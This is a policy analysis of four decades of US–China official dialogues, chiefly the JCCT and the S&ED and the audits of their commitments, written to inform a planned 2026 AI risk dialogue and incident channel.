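# What US–China dialogues on trade, climate, cyber, drugs and security delivered, and what that suggests for an AI risk channel

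## How US–China dialogues work and how their results can be judged

Since 1983 the United States and China have held many official dialogues, meaning recurring meetings with a name, an agenda and lead agencies on both sides. Their subjects have included trade, finance, human rights, military safety, cyber security, climate and narcotics. Some ran for decades, others for a year or two.

In September 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed to hold a dialogue on artificial intelligence, which should meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. These agreements give a practical reason to ask what four decades of official talks have produced and how long such talks last.

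Americans disagree about what the earlier dialogues achieved. Critics dismiss the largest, the Obama-era Strategic and Economic Dialogue (S&ED), as a talking shop. Its defenders say China kept most of its promises, citing an audit that the National Committee on American Foreign Policy announced in *Lessons Learned from the U.S.-China S&ED* (2021). Some of this disagreement is real, and some arises because the two camps count different things.

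### Four forms of dialogue

The broadest form is the cabinet-level dialogue, in which ministers meet about once a year to discuss issues that span many departments. The oldest is the Joint Commission on Commerce and Trade (JCCT). According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), in *U.S.-China Trade* (2014), the US commerce secretary and China's commerce minister chaired it from 1983 to 2003. The two governments then raised its rank, and from 2004 the commerce secretary and the US Trade Representative, the president's chief trade negotiator, chaired it with a Chinese vice premier. The S&ED, which began in 2009, had two tracks. The secretary of state and China's state councillor for foreign affairs chaired the political track, and the treasury secretary and a vice premier chaired the economic one.

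Rank matters because of how the Chinese government works. Henry Paulson, the treasury secretary who started the S&ED's predecessor, argued that US departments had achieved little by lobbying their Chinese counterparts separately, because a single Chinese ministry often lacked the authority to make the change. The Congressional Research Service, in *The U.S.-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue (S&ED)* (2015), adds that both presidents named the chairs their "special representatives", with power to coordinate other agencies. But meetings at this rank left little time for discussion. About 400 Chinese officials attended the 2015 round in Washington, and the main event lasted two days. Daniel Jasper of the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation, who helped to lead the audit of the S&ED, had heard principals say that they got only a few minutes to speak.

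So ministers settle little in their meetings. Jasper, interviewed for The China Project's *What the U.S. got out of China engagement through the S&ED*, says that working-level officials who are stuck on an issue pass it up to the ministers, the Chinese ministers send an instruction back down, and the next working-level round gets further. He concedes that this is a gross simplification. But it explains why a vague ministerial statement can have some use, since a Chinese official can take it home and find in it a mandate for his subordinates.

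Single-subject working groups handle the detail. Officials below cabinet rank staff them, and the lead agency changes with the subject. The JCCT had 16 such groups when GAO examined it. On the American side, the agriculture department and the Trade Representative's office ran the farm group, while the commerce department and the Environmental Protection Agency shared the environment group. The intellectual property group met twice a year, but the steel group, which dated from 2005, had met four times in all. Rorry Daniels, another of the S&ED's auditors, thinks the personal contacts officials made at this level were valuable in themselves, because people in Washington knew whom to call when an unforeseen crisis came up.

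Unlike these two forms, a signed agreement with its own consultation office gives a government a remedy when the other side breaks its word. The one example is the Phase One trade agreement, which the two governments signed on 15 January 2020 and which took effect a month later. According to the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR 2020), each side opens a Bilateral Evaluation and Dispute Resolution Office, and officials from the two offices meet every month. A deputy trade representative and a Chinese vice minister meet every quarter, and the Trade Representative and a vice premier meet twice a year. The two governments handle complaints themselves, without an outside judge at any stage. A government with a complaint files an "appeal" with the other side's office, and the complaint then moves up through the same three levels over roughly 90 days. If nobody resolves it, the complaining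 government may retaliate in proportion after giving notice.

A crisis line is a kind of incident channel, a standing connection through which one government can promptly warn or question the other about a dangerous event. The United States and China have two. One links the presidents; Pacific Forum (2022) dates the agreement on it to 1997, and War on the Rocks dates the link to 1998. The other, the Defense Telephone Link, connects the Pentagon with China's defence ministry. Pentagon officials announced the formal agreement on 29 February 2008, after years of talks (Patterson, *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries*). The military line's purpose, according to a later annex reproduced by the USC U.S.-China Institute, is to "improve and normalize mutual notification of military crisis information". Because a crisis line has no annual meeting or list of promises, it has to be judged by whether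 someone with authority answers when the other side calls, and years can pass without an important call.

### How a fact sheet comes about

After a cabinet-level meeting, one or both governments publish a fact sheet, which is the main written record of what they promised. The drafting begins months earlier. According to GAO, the US Treasury prepared for the economic track of the S&ED by collecting priorities from other American agencies and exchanging them with its Chinese counterparts, and the two sides then bargained over the wording. US officials reviewed the old text to see where the previous year's promises stood, which sometimes led to a follow-on promise. The bargaining continued into the meeting itself. JCCT negotiators also argued over language immediately before and during the plenary. From 2010 they also held a mid-year review, where they discussed selected promises from the year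 before and proposed results for the next plenary.

What a fact sheet is evidence of depends on who issued it. The Treasury and China published the S&ED's economic sheet jointly, and the Treasury then issued its own to explain the benefits for American workers and companies. The JCCT sheet came from the US commerce department and the Trade Representative's office. A joint text is evidence that both governments accepted the wording, while a text from one side is evidence of how that side understood the deal or wanted its public to understand it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) is a one-sided text. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts of the September 2026 agreement. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026" and China's State Council "in November 2026",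 and they gave the dialogue different names. These differences are trivial, but a discrepancy over a quantity of goods or a list of chemicals would matter.

The published evidence also shows much more about China's conduct than about America's. American negotiators often sought precise changes to Chinese regulations, while Chinese negotiators seldom sought such changes to American regulations. Susan Thornton, a former US diplomat who worked on the S&ED, suggests in the interview with The China Project that Chinese officials had heard many times that only Congress can change American law, and had stopped expecting a dialogue to do it. GAO also left out of its inventory any promises made by the United States alone.

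### Output, outcome and three questions

Jasper distinguishes between a meeting's outputs, such as a statement, a list of commitments or a date for another meeting, and its outcomes, which are what later happens in the world. Official papers blur this distinction because fact sheets routinely call their contents "outcomes", and people who study them have adopted the usage.

Suppose that officials meet in June and publish a promise that China will abolish its import licence for hearing aids by December. The promise is an output, as is the follow-up meeting they schedule for September. If the ministry repeals the licence rule in November, the repeal is an outcome. The promise and the repeal together make a delivery, which is a commitment followed by an outcome that an outsider can check from public evidence. This still counts as a delivery if another ministry introduces a costly test for imported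 hearing aids in January and imports end up no higher than before. A senior US official argued to GAO for commitments on sales for much the same reason, since a government can remove one trade barrier and put up another. American agencies could name only one commitment in either the JCCT or the S&ED that tied success to sales.

Three questions follow for any commitment.

1. Was it specific enough to check?
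2. Did the promised thing happen?
3. Would it have happened without the talks?

Some commitments are much easier to check than others. In 2011 China agreed to publish its procedures for certain telecommunications licences by the end of that year, so anyone could check on 1 January whether it had. But the S&ED auditors had to devise their own measure for a promise to strengthen cooperation in Africa's Great Lakes region. US officials told GAO that a new law or accession to a treaty is easier to measure than a promise to reaffirm a policy or move in some general direction. Fewer than one in five of the Chinese commitments that GAO listed had a deadline. For the rest, officials assumed that the work would be done by the next annual meeting or regarded the promise as permanent. When China made the same promise in several years, GAO counted it each time, so a long list of commitments can contain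 considerably fewer distinct promises than its length suggests.

The strength of the evidence that a government kept a promise depends on its source. A published regulation is the best evidence because it doesn't rely on anyone's account. Reports from people with money at stake are the next best. Industry representatives in China, for instance, told the US embassy that Beijing had effectively carried out a 2009 promise to remove redundant recall rules for medical devices. Reports from the government that made the promise are weaker evidence, even though they may well be accurate. An example is what Chinese officials told American counterparts about closing websites that sold counterfeit medicines. For many commitments, the S&ED auditors searched open sources and found no evidence either way. Any count should list these separately from broken promises.

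The last question is the hardest, and critics of engagement raise it most, arguing that China promised only what it already meant to do. Jasper answers that statistics can show correlation but never causation. He is nearly right about diplomatic dialogues, which can't be tested in controlled experiments, though such experiments can show causation in other fields. He and his colleagues took the joint statements at face value and did not try to apportion credit, although some of their interviewees complained that the State Department and the Treasury claimed successes that had nothing to do with the S&ED.

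He has two further replies. The first is that even if China would have acted anyway, the Americans helped shape the new rules, because the two sides came to share draft laws. The second is that China has drifted away from American interests since the S&ED ended. The first is stronger, because a trade war and a pandemic fell in the same years and could explain the drift by themselves. It is more useful to check whether Beijing had announced a measure before Washington raised it, how soon the measure followed the meeting, and whether China had its own motive. Kaiser Kuo, who conducted the interview, attributes much of China's progress on protecting intellectual property to Chinese companies that by then had inventions to protect from one another. A commitment can therefore count as delivered even if the talks did little to bring it about.

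### How dialogues stop

A dialogue can stop in three ways, and they mean different things. The first is suspension, in which a government announces that it is halting a mechanism, usually in protest at something unrelated. Both governments have done this. Washington suspended military contacts in 1989 over the Tiananmen crackdown and re-engaged in 1993, as Kan records in the Congressional Research Service study *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (2011). China's armed forces suspended their side of the dialogue in October 2008 over US arms sales to Taiwan, according to the study's 2009 edition.

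The most sweeping example came after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. In *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022), China cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended five other kinds of cooperation, including counternarcotics work and climate talks. But The Watch reports that officials later held one of the cancelled series, the maritime safety talks, in Shanghai in April 2025. According to War on the Rocks, Beijing habitually cuts contacts during a crisis and negotiates their renewal afterwards.

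A dialogue lapses when the next meeting fails to take place and nobody announces an end to the talks. This often happens because a new administration has come in, and an outsider may need a year or more to be sure of it. The security and diplomatic dialogue that the two governments set up in 2017 seems to have lapsed, since the Trump administration had abandoned it by 2019, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2021). An earlier AI channel, which opened in Geneva in May 2024, seems to have lapsed too. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that it did not outlive the Biden administration. A lapse suggests that someone had stopped caring about the talks, whereas a suspension at least shows that one side thought them worth withholding.

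The remaining way is replacement under a new name. The Strategic Economic Dialogue (SED) held five rounds between December 2006 and December 2008. In April 2009 Presidents Obama and Hu widened it, gave it a second track and renamed it the S&ED. The SED lasted two years under its own name, or ten if its successor is counted as the same dialogue. Counting them together is fairer here, because the Treasury kept the economic lead and the subject carried over. The case for continuity is weaker where the leads change or years pass between the old body and the new. The same judgement is needed for the economic working groups of 2023 and for the two boards, one for trade and one for investment, that the presidents planned in May 2026 and activated that September, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

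### The ten mechanisms and the presidencies

The table lists ten mechanisms, or families of them, in order of their starting dates. The spans include any gaps and successors.

| Mechanism | Form | Years | US presidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission on Commerce and Trade | Cabinet-level dialogue | 1983–2016 | Reagan to Obama |
| Human rights dialogue | Single-subject talks | 1990–2015 | George H. W. Bush to Obama |
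| Military safety talks and crisis lines | Single-subject talks; crisis lines | 1998–2026 | Clinton to Trump (second term) |
| SED, then S&ED | Cabinet-level dialogue | 2006–2016 | George W. Bush, Obama |
| Climate working groups | Working groups | 2013–2024 | Obama, Biden |
| Cyber working group and cyber agreement | Working group, then a leaders' agreement | Group from 2013, agreement in 2015 | Obama |
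| Comprehensive Dialogue | Cabinet-level dialogue | From 2017 | Trump (first term) |
| Fentanyl cooperation | Leaders' promises, then a working group | 2018–2026 | Trump (first term), Biden, Trump (second term) |
| Phase One trade agreement | Signed agreement with consultation offices | In force from 2020 | Trump (first term), Biden |
| Economic, financial and commercial working groups, then the boards | Working groups, then boards | 2023–2026 | Biden, Trump (second term) |

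## The Joint Commission on Commerce and Trade, 1983–2016

The Joint Commission on Commerce and Trade (JCCT) lasted 33 years, longer than any of the other nine mechanisms. The two governments set it up in 1983 to deal with trade disputes and promote business between the two countries. Starting in 2004, they gave it a higher rank to help it handle the most important disputes more effectively.

The commission worked on a yearly cycle. Its 16 working groups met during the year, and from 2010 officials held a mid-year review. The two countries took turns hosting the plenary, which met in Washington in December 2012 and in Beijing in December 2013. They added working groups as their trade changed, and ran seminars and exchanges on subjects on which they were not yet ready to make commitments.

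By the early 2010s, US imports from China exceeded US exports there by over $300 billion a year. Some observers and policymakers had begun to ask which promises China had kept and what the American economy had gained from them. Three members of the House of Representatives asked GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, to review China's promises in the JCCT and in the parallel cabinet-level economic dialogue.

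### The audit of 2014

GAO's auditors worked from May 2012 to February 2014. They divided the official fact sheets from the JCCT's 2004 to 2012 meetings, and from the other dialogue's meetings up to 2013, into individual commitments. American officials wrote the JCCT sheets as bulleted lists, so the auditors generally counted each bullet as one commitment. The other dialogue's sheets were written in paragraphs until 2013, and the auditors split some of these based on whether a paragraph contained more than one intended action and whether it set a deadline. Two GAO analysts then sorted the commitments by subject and checked each other's work, and the whole team reviewed every commitment. The auditors acknowledged that there is no single way to count. Counting each paragraph as one commitment would have produced a lower total.

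Their own total was 298 Chinese commitments on trade and investment, 184 of them in the JCCT since 2004 and 114 in the parallel dialogue since 2007. The JCCT's commitments were more concrete, with 110 of them naming a particular industry, compared with 11 in the other dialogue. China alone made about three quarters of the JCCT commitments, whereas about three quarters of those in the other dialogue were joint statements by both governments. Intellectual property was the JCCT's largest subject, with 62 commitments, followed by technical and regulatory barriers such as product standards and testing rules, with 45. But only 17 percent of the JCCT's commitments and 18 percent of the other dialogue's set a deadline, or about 50 in total.

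GAO examined how American agencies followed up the 298 promises and what those agencies told Congress. It did not work out how many of the promises China had kept, so anyone who wants to know how well the JCCT worked has to look at individual cases.

They found no single document in which the agencies tracked the promises made in either dialogue. One Commerce Department official kept a spreadsheet of JCCT promises for personal use, but it did not represent the department's official view. Otherwise, staff relied largely on the briefing papers they wrote for senior officials before meetings. The State Department did keep a single spreadsheet for the political track of the parallel dialogue, so tracking promises this way was evidently manageable.

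Public information was scattered across nine yearly reports by the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), only one of which dealt solely with China. A reader following one promise might have to look under several headings. In 2012, for instance, China promised to issue a catalogue for the purchase of official vehicles. USTR discussed this promise under intellectual property in one report and under innovation and technology transfer in another.

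The auditors searched all nine reports for updates on the promises China made in 2010 and 2011, and found nothing on several of them. In 2010 China promised in the JCCT that its companies, including state-owned ones, would buy and sell on purely commercial grounds. That would have been a very large change, but USTR never reported the outcome. In 2011 China promised to join an information exchange on medical device standards the following year. Somebody in the US government must have known whether the exchange took place, but USTR's reports for 2012 and 2013 did not mention it.

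GAO's review of software commitments went back further, to 2008. American officials wanted Chinese government offices and state-owned companies to stop using unlicensed software, a goal they called software legalisation. China made ten promises about it between 2008 and 2011, nine of them in the JCCT. GAO could not clearly establish from USTR's reports what had happened to most of the ten.

USTR gave conflicting accounts of whether China had kept one of its commitments. In 2011 China promised to finish legalising software in provincial governments by mid-2012 and to publish the results of its software audits. In its 2013 National Trade Estimate, a yearly report on foreign trade barriers, USTR wrote that too little information had been published to verify that China had finished. A month later, in its yearly report on intellectual property, USTR stated that China had finished. GAO could not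 tell whether China had failed to complete the work or had only failed to report it. If China had published the audit results as promised, outsiders could have checked.

USTR disputed much of this in its reply. It argued that counting promises by subject can mislead because some matter much more than others. GAO agreed that promises differ in importance but thought the totals were still useful. USTR also said that its reports and meetings with Congress already gave comprehensive information, and that not every promise deserved a mention. This argument was weaker, because USTR conceded in the same reply that GAO had found promises whose status USTR should have reported but had not. The commerce department worried about the resources that fuller reporting would take.

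A better reason for officials' reticence was that public disclosures could put the United States at a disadvantage in ongoing talks. GAO answered that agencies could report to Congress in confidence where necessary.

GAO later closed its recommendation as implemented, on fairly weak grounds. USTR had rearranged the China material in its trade barriers report for 2014 and added information on one promise it had previously left out. It had also named its yearly report on China's compliance with World Trade Organization (WTO) rules as the comprehensive source, but USTR officials had already described that report to the auditors as the main one.

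### Promises kept and promises repeated

The best-documented result of the JCCT is a judicial interpretation by China's Supreme People's Court that makes those who facilitate online infringement of intellectual property jointly liable. In 2009 the two governments held a JCCT programme, with officials and private participants, on who is legally liable for such infringement. China made promises on the subject in 2010 and 2012, and the court then published the interpretation. The text is public, so anyone can confirm that it exists. It is less certain that the promises led to the interpretation, because that claim comes from US officials.

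China also seems to have kept its 2009 promise on medical device recalls, though the only evidence is the word of local industry representatives. GAO also interviewed trade associations, but it did not survey companies, and one industry's favourable report isn't evidence of what American business as a whole thought of the JCCT. Both successes involved a definite change to written rules, which is probably what this kind of dialogue does best.

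The promises on pirated software went less well. In 2004 China promised to extend its ban on such software from central and provincial agencies to local governments. It added state-owned companies in 2006. In 2010 it promised that government agencies would have money to buy legal software, and systems to keep track of it. GAO counted 22 software promises up to 2013, 18 of them made in the JCCT.

The later promises in this list addressed practical causes of piracy, such as offices without a budget for licences, which could be read as progress. But the 2011 promise was to clean up piracy in provincial agencies, which the ban had covered since before 2004. Officials in the JCCT's intellectual property group told GAO that the group had played a key role in following up these promises, so the US government may have known more about them than it published.

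### The offers to join the procurement agreement

China's other often-repeated promise was about government purchasing. China kept this one, but American companies still didn't get what they wanted.

Members of the WTO's Government Procurement Agreement (GPA) open some of their government contracts to one another's companies. The agreement binds only the WTO members that choose to join, which in 2014 meant the United States and 41 others. Each applicant negotiates its own terms with the existing members, and a schedule sets them out (Baker McKenzie 2019). The applicant offers a list of the ministries, provinces and state-owned companies it will open to foreign bidders, and the members say whether the list is long enough. Harpaz and Peled, in *The Stalemate in China's GPA Accession Negotiations*, put the market the agreement covers at $1.7 trillion a year and China's government purchasing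 at over $280 billion.

When China joined the WTO in 2001, it undertook to open negotiations on joining the Government Procurement Agreement, and it applied in December 2007, according to the trade blog Djaghe. The United States then used both cabinet dialogues to press for better terms. In 2009 China promised only a report on the improvements its next offer would contain. Its later promises were more concrete, as GAO's account of each one shows.

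In May 2010, in the parallel dialogue, China promised a revised offer by July and submitted one. USTR reported that the next offer should include provincial and local bodies and certain state-owned companies.

At the JCCT in December 2010, China promised a second revised offer before the WTO procurement committee's last meeting of 2011, after consulting within its government about which bodies to include. It submitted that offer too, and the list covered provincial and municipal bodies for the first time, as the WTO's *Government Procurement Agreement* (2012) records. USTR now objected that China had left out too many state-owned companies.

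In May 2012, again in the parallel dialogue, China promised to submit, before the committee's last meeting of that year, a comprehensive new offer that would respond to the members' requests. The third revised offer arrived in November. USTR reported concerns about this one too, and in July 2013 China promised another.

The three promises of 2010 and 2012 were specific and had deadlines, and China submitted a document for each, so on a strict count it delivered on all three. But their purpose was to let American companies compete for Chinese government contracts, which required China to join the procurement agreement on terms its members would accept. China had promised only to submit an offer, and it could meet the deadline with one that left out most of its large state-owned companies. American negotiators evidently saw the problem, because they moved from asking for a revised offer to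 asking for particular things in it, though China still decided how far to meet the members' requests.

The promises had some value, since the second revised offer covered more than the first. It is less clear whether the dialogues caused the improvement, because China had been under a WTO obligation to negotiate since 2001 and the agreement's other members were making their own requests. The American talks probably affected when China made its offers more than whether it made them.

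Even that effect did not last. China made further offers until the end of 2014, then none for nearly five years, although both cabinet dialogues continued until 2016. Inside Trade's *China reiterates intent to submit revised GPA offer; still no timetable* reports that, at one committee session during the gap, Chinese representatives said they were making progress on a sixth revision but had met institutional and technical obstacles. Their delegation included people from the State Grid Corporation, the state-owned electricity company.

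The sixth revised offer came on 21 October 2019. Harpaz and Peled call it the seventh, presumably because they count the original offer. Djaghe reports that it covered all the provinces and all construction services, and added military bodies and 16 state-owned companies. This was much of what USTR had been asking for since 2010, but it came three years after the JCCT had stopped meeting, so it is hard to give the JCCT much credit. The committee's chairman called the offer "a very significant development", and Kanth (2019), in *Major ICs cautiously welcome China's latest offer for acceding to GPA*, quoted a trade envoy who thought it set the stage for China to join the following year.

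China did not join the following year. According to Djaghe, its negotiations were still open as of December 2025, 18 years after it applied, and it had made no new offer since 2019. One obstacle was China's insistence on transitional measures that the agreement reserves for developing countries. In September 2025, however, China announced that it would no longer seek new special treatment of that kind in WTO negotiations, and it indicated that its next offer would reflect this.

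### USTR's later verdict and the end of the commission

USTR co-chaired the JCCT and defended its own reporting on it in 2014, but its later judgement was harsh. Inside Trade's *NTE skewers China over broken promises and WTO's inability to address them* describes an edition of the National Trade Estimate in which USTR said repeatedly that China made commitments and never fulfilled them, including some from the JCCT. That is too sweeping, since China did produce the court interpretation and the procurement offers. It also rests on selected examples, because neither USTR nor GAO had published a count of how many promises China kept.

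Another USTR criticism fits the evidence better. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *China, Not U.S., Is Pursuing Trade Decoupling, USTR Says*, USTR preferred talks about its most fundamental concerns to "resuming dialogues focused on isolated issues". China could rewrite its recall rules for medical devices without changing how the state supports and directs industry. The JCCT did produce a promise on that larger subject, that state-owned companies would trade on commercial grounds, but it had no visible result.

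Neither government seems to have announced the end of the JCCT. It held no plenary after 2016, and in April 2017 Presidents Trump and Xi set up a new economic dialogue. GAO wrote that the new body "appears to have assumed" the trade and investment work of both earlier dialogues. The treasury and commerce secretaries chaired it for the United States, and USTR had no defined role. Because the new dialogue had different leadership and a wider subject, the JCCT is best counted as having lapsed after a change of administration rather than as having continued under another name. The JCCT's promises were political commitments without legal force, whereas the Phase One agreement of 2020 let either government retaliate over a broken promise without first getting a WTO ruling.

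## The Strategic Economic Dialogue and its successor, 2006–2016

For its last ten years, the JCCT covered the same subject as a second cabinet-level dialogue, which Henry Paulson started in 2006 and the US Treasury ran. In his memoir, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, Paulson complained that American dealings with China had become "mired in perhaps a hundred diffuse low-level exchanges". He wanted a process led from the top that would address long-term concerns and still produce short-term results.

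The Strategic Economic Dialogue (SED) met five times, the last in December 2008. The Americans asked for changes ranging from faster reform of China's currency to an end to Chinese restrictions on US beef. They also wanted China to build a social safety net, since families who expect help with illness and old age have less reason to save and can spend more. Its successor under Obama, the Strategic and Economic Dialogue (S&ED), met eight times, once a year from July 2009 to 2016.

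### Why Washington joined the two tracks

Under George W. Bush, American officials discussed security with China in a separate Senior Dialogue, usually at the level of a deputy secretary or under secretary of state. When Obama took office, everyone in Washington expected the Treasury's talks to continue, because the financial crisis had American and Chinese officials in contact almost daily. Officials disagreed about whether to merge those talks with the Senior Dialogue. Susan Thornton, who was working on China at the State Department, told The China Project that Treasury officials suspected State of trying to take over their territory.

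Thornton gives a different explanation. Officials could prepare economic topics so that each meeting had some progress to announce, while the security talks returned to disputes that hardly changed. The Chinese side put its effort into the economic talks, and American national security officials came to think that the relationship was weighted too heavily toward economics. A merged dialogue would give security equal standing and might also get American agencies to coordinate. She says China's leaders supported the larger format but did not design it. Thornton was on one side of this dispute, but her account explains why the State Department wanted a dialogue that the Treasury already had.

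The merger brought security questions to senior ministers but did not reliably produce results on them. At the June 2015 round, Treasury Secretary Jacob Lew complained about government-sponsored hacking to steal company secrets, and Obama raised the subject with the visiting delegation. The Congressional Research Service found no specific Chinese commitment on it. The two countries reached an agreement that September outside the S&ED, though Thornton credits contacts that officials had made through the dialogue.

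The merger also made it hard to keep anyone out. Other cabinet secretaries wanted to meet their Chinese counterparts, so the organisers added their subjects to the agenda, eventually including how to set up national parks. For one Washington round, the organisers curtained off parts of the Reagan Building's atrium as meeting rooms. The published lists of results also grew long, with 967 items between 2010 and 2016, according to Yicai Global's *The Case for Sustained Sino-US Engagement* (2021), or about 138 a year.

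### How the annual meeting and the working-level talks fed each other

Nathan Sheets, a Treasury under secretary, described the S&ED as "not an event, but rather a mechanism". Officials negotiated all year, and the ministers' meeting gave them a deadline. *The evidence is in* (2021), a Responsible Statecraft article in favour of reviving such talks, explains that each government first had to combine its agencies' requests into one list, then bargain over the other side's list in time for the meeting. It argues that disputes would have drifted without the deadline.

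The S&ED and the JCCT at first competed over which issues each would handle, but they settled into a regular schedule, with the S&ED in summer and the JCCT in winter. American officials could seek a promise at one and ask about progress at the other six months later, which Daniel Jasper's interviewees called two bites of the apple.

The ministers' approval also helped working-level officials get meetings. Thornton recalls an under secretary of state who wanted China's agreement to a marine conservation area in the Antarctic and could not find out why the Chinese would not discuss it. The Chinese coast guard turned out to have some authority over the decision. Coast guard officials took part in the S&ED, so the Americans could meet the right person there, and the two sides eventually made progress. Thornton doubts that the Chinese official would have felt safe meeting the Americans without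 a dialogue that China's leaders had publicly endorsed.

But the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argued in 2013 that the pressure to announce something at every round distracted both governments from long-term cooperation, which was the purpose of the dialogue. An annual deadline gives officials a reason to choose promises they can have ready in time.

### The audit of 2021

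GAO's inventory covered only the trade and investment promises. A broader audit appeared in September 2021, nearly five years after the Obama administration ended. The National Committee on American Foreign Policy (NCAFP) and the American Friends Service Committee ran it with four independent researchers to find out what had happened to everything on the lists from 2010 to 2016.

A team of six divided the items, about 150 to each person. The researchers first checked whether an item contained a commitment, and then whether that commitment was measurable. They searched open sources for evidence such as a new Chinese regulation, a signed agreement or emissions data. When those sources were not enough, they interviewed people who had worked on the S&ED, mostly working-level American officials from the Departments of State, the Treasury, Energy and Homeland Security, and other agencies.

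NCAFP's *Strategic & Economic Dialogue Databases* presents the audit's results in two online spreadsheets, one for the State Department's items and one for the Treasury's. Each row gives the original text, the commitments the researchers found in it, whether those were measurable and verifiable, and how far the governments had got in meeting them. The organisers accept corrections backed by a credible source. This is far better record-keeping than the JCCT ever had, and sceptics can check the audit row by row.

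The headline finding, that China "kept the vast majority of their commitments", is much less precise. Jasper states it in the announcement, NCAFP's *Engagement Revisited* (2021). The announcement doesn't give the number of commitments that the governments kept, that they broke or that nobody could check, so the claim is only the auditors' own summary.

Those numbers would matter a great deal because the share of commitments kept depends on whether the unchecked ones are counted. Suppose the lists contained 900 commitments, the auditors could check 500, and the governments had kept 450 of those. The rate would be 90 percent of the commitments checked but half of the total, and either figure could appear in an honest summary. The actual gap may be large, given how many commitments Rorry Daniels and her fellow auditors could not check.

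The total number of commitments is uncertain. The announcement refers to "nearly 1,000 commitments", but 967 is the number of items on the lists, and the researchers first had to find out which items contained a commitment. Some were statements of principle that promised nothing specific, and others may have contained several promises.

The people who ran the audit were not neutral. The NCAFP describes itself as nonpartisan and works to resolve conflicts that threaten American interests. The American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation, says it aims for a world free of violence in its announcement, *Researchers find engagement with China yielded significant benefits to the United States* (2021). Thornton, who oversaw the project, had worked on the dialogue she was assessing. Mark Kruger, who admired the full report and summarised it for Yicai Global, writes that it was meant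 to convince American policymakers to restore regular talks.

The individual findings could still be correct, since whether a Chinese regulation exists doesn't depend on who looks it up. But the auditors had more freedom in choosing which results to highlight and in judging how much credit the dialogue deserved, and the officials they interviewed had reason to think well of their own work. The auditors' factual claims about particular cases therefore deserve more trust than their claim about the "vast majority".

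### The financial crisis

Both the auditors and their interviewees put economic coordination after the 2008 crash first among the dialogues' results. Some interviewees thought it critical that the SED already existed when the crisis began, because each government could easily have misread the other's emergency measures. This is plausible but hard to test, since it depends on mistakes that did not happen. Thornton also says that the United States was in similarly urgent contact with other countries. She describes a series of economic policy meetings in Washington, London and Pittsburgh, where the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, met in 2008 and 2009. The SED and S&ED probably supplemented those summits usefully.

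Jasper's most specific example is over-the-counter derivatives, contracts such as swaps that two parties make directly instead of on an exchange. No central body saw these contracts, so regulators in 2008 could not tell which banks owed what to whom. In the S&ED, both governments promised reforms, and Responsible Statecraft reports that both followed through. If so, they kept promises on a technical subject where a failure to do so would have been fairly easy to spot. The dialogue's contribution is doubtful, though, because the G20's leaders had already agreed to reform these contracts at Pittsburgh in September 2009.

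The two governments also promised that China would consume more and the United States would save more. According to Yicai Global, by the end of the S&ED, Chinese consumption had risen from 49 to 55 percent of GDP and the United States had cut its deficit spending by almost two thirds.

The American half shows how weak this kind of evidence can be. A government's deficit normally shrinks when an economy recovers from a deep recession, because tax revenue rises and emergency spending ends. Congress decides taxes and spending, and no dialogue could bind it. Jasper mentions health care reform as one way Washington sought to improve its finances, but Obama had campaigned on it and would have pursued it even if the S&ED had never met.

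### The exchange rate and China's surplus

The rise in Chinese consumption has a better claim to attention because it bears on Washington's main economic complaint. American officials believed that China held down the value of its currency, the renminbi, which made Chinese exports cheap and helped to produce a large surplus with the rest of the world. Consumption affects that surplus through an accounting rule:

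external surplus = national saving − investment at home

If a country consumes six percentage points more of its income, it saves six points less, and its surplus shrinks by the same amount unless investment also falls. So when the United States asked China to build a safety net and complained about the renminbi, it was trying to reduce the same surplus in two ways.

Between the start of the SED and the end of the S&ED, the renminbi rose against the dollar and China's surplus became much smaller relative to its economy, as Washington had wanted in 2006. But the crisis had also cut foreign demand for Chinese goods, which would have reduced the surplus even without any promise from Beijing. The consumption figure has a similar weakness because it is a share of GDP, so it can rise when exports or investment slow, even if Chinese households' spending is not growing any faster.

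The wording of the currency promises makes them hard to judge. Reducing China's surplus was already a concern in U.S. Treasury's *Second Meeting of the U.S.-China Strategic & Economic Dialogue* (2010), a fact sheet for American readers. Five years later, U.S. Treasury's *2015 U.S. China Strategic and Economic Dialogue U.S. Fact Sheet* (2015) announced that China had promised to let the renminbi move more freely and to give markets a larger part in setting its value. That wording sets no target rate or date, so almost any change in that direction would satisfy it, and the Treasury could ask for further movement the following year.

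The American request was also flawed. Washington wanted the market to set the renminbi's value because it expected the market to push it up. By the 2016 round the worry was that the renminbi might fall, and Chinese officials used the meeting to insist there was no basis for a sustained depreciation. If Beijing had let the market decide and the renminbi had dropped, it would have kept its promise while worsening the problem the Americans were complaining about. The currency talks were therefore a partial success at best. The change Washington wanted took place over the decade, but nobody has shown how much of it came from the dialogue.

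### The Ebola response

The cooperation against Ebola in West Africa in 2014 was a different kind of result because nobody could have promised it before the outbreak. Daniels traces it to the SARS epidemic of the early 2000s, after which American and Chinese health officials worked together on infectious disease and later avian flu. In West Africa, the Americans contributed much of the technical expertise, while China provided resources and set up containment centres. She believes the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention at one point had up to ten American staff in Beijing and perhaps 50 local employees.

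It is hard to say what the S&ED added, because the cooperation began several years before it and a spreading epidemic gave both governments a strong reason to act. The dialogue could offer regular contact and ministers' approval for the health officials' work. The evidence for even this comes from the auditors and the officials they interviewed.

American law limited the cooperation. The Foreign Assistance Act of 1961 restricts aid to communist countries, and Jasper says it kept the US aid agency out of some joint work with China. He had heard that at health training sessions in Africa, which the two governments had agreed to host together, the Americans had to ask the Chinese officials to leave before the sessions could begin. The executive branch had promised cooperation without checking what Congress allowed.

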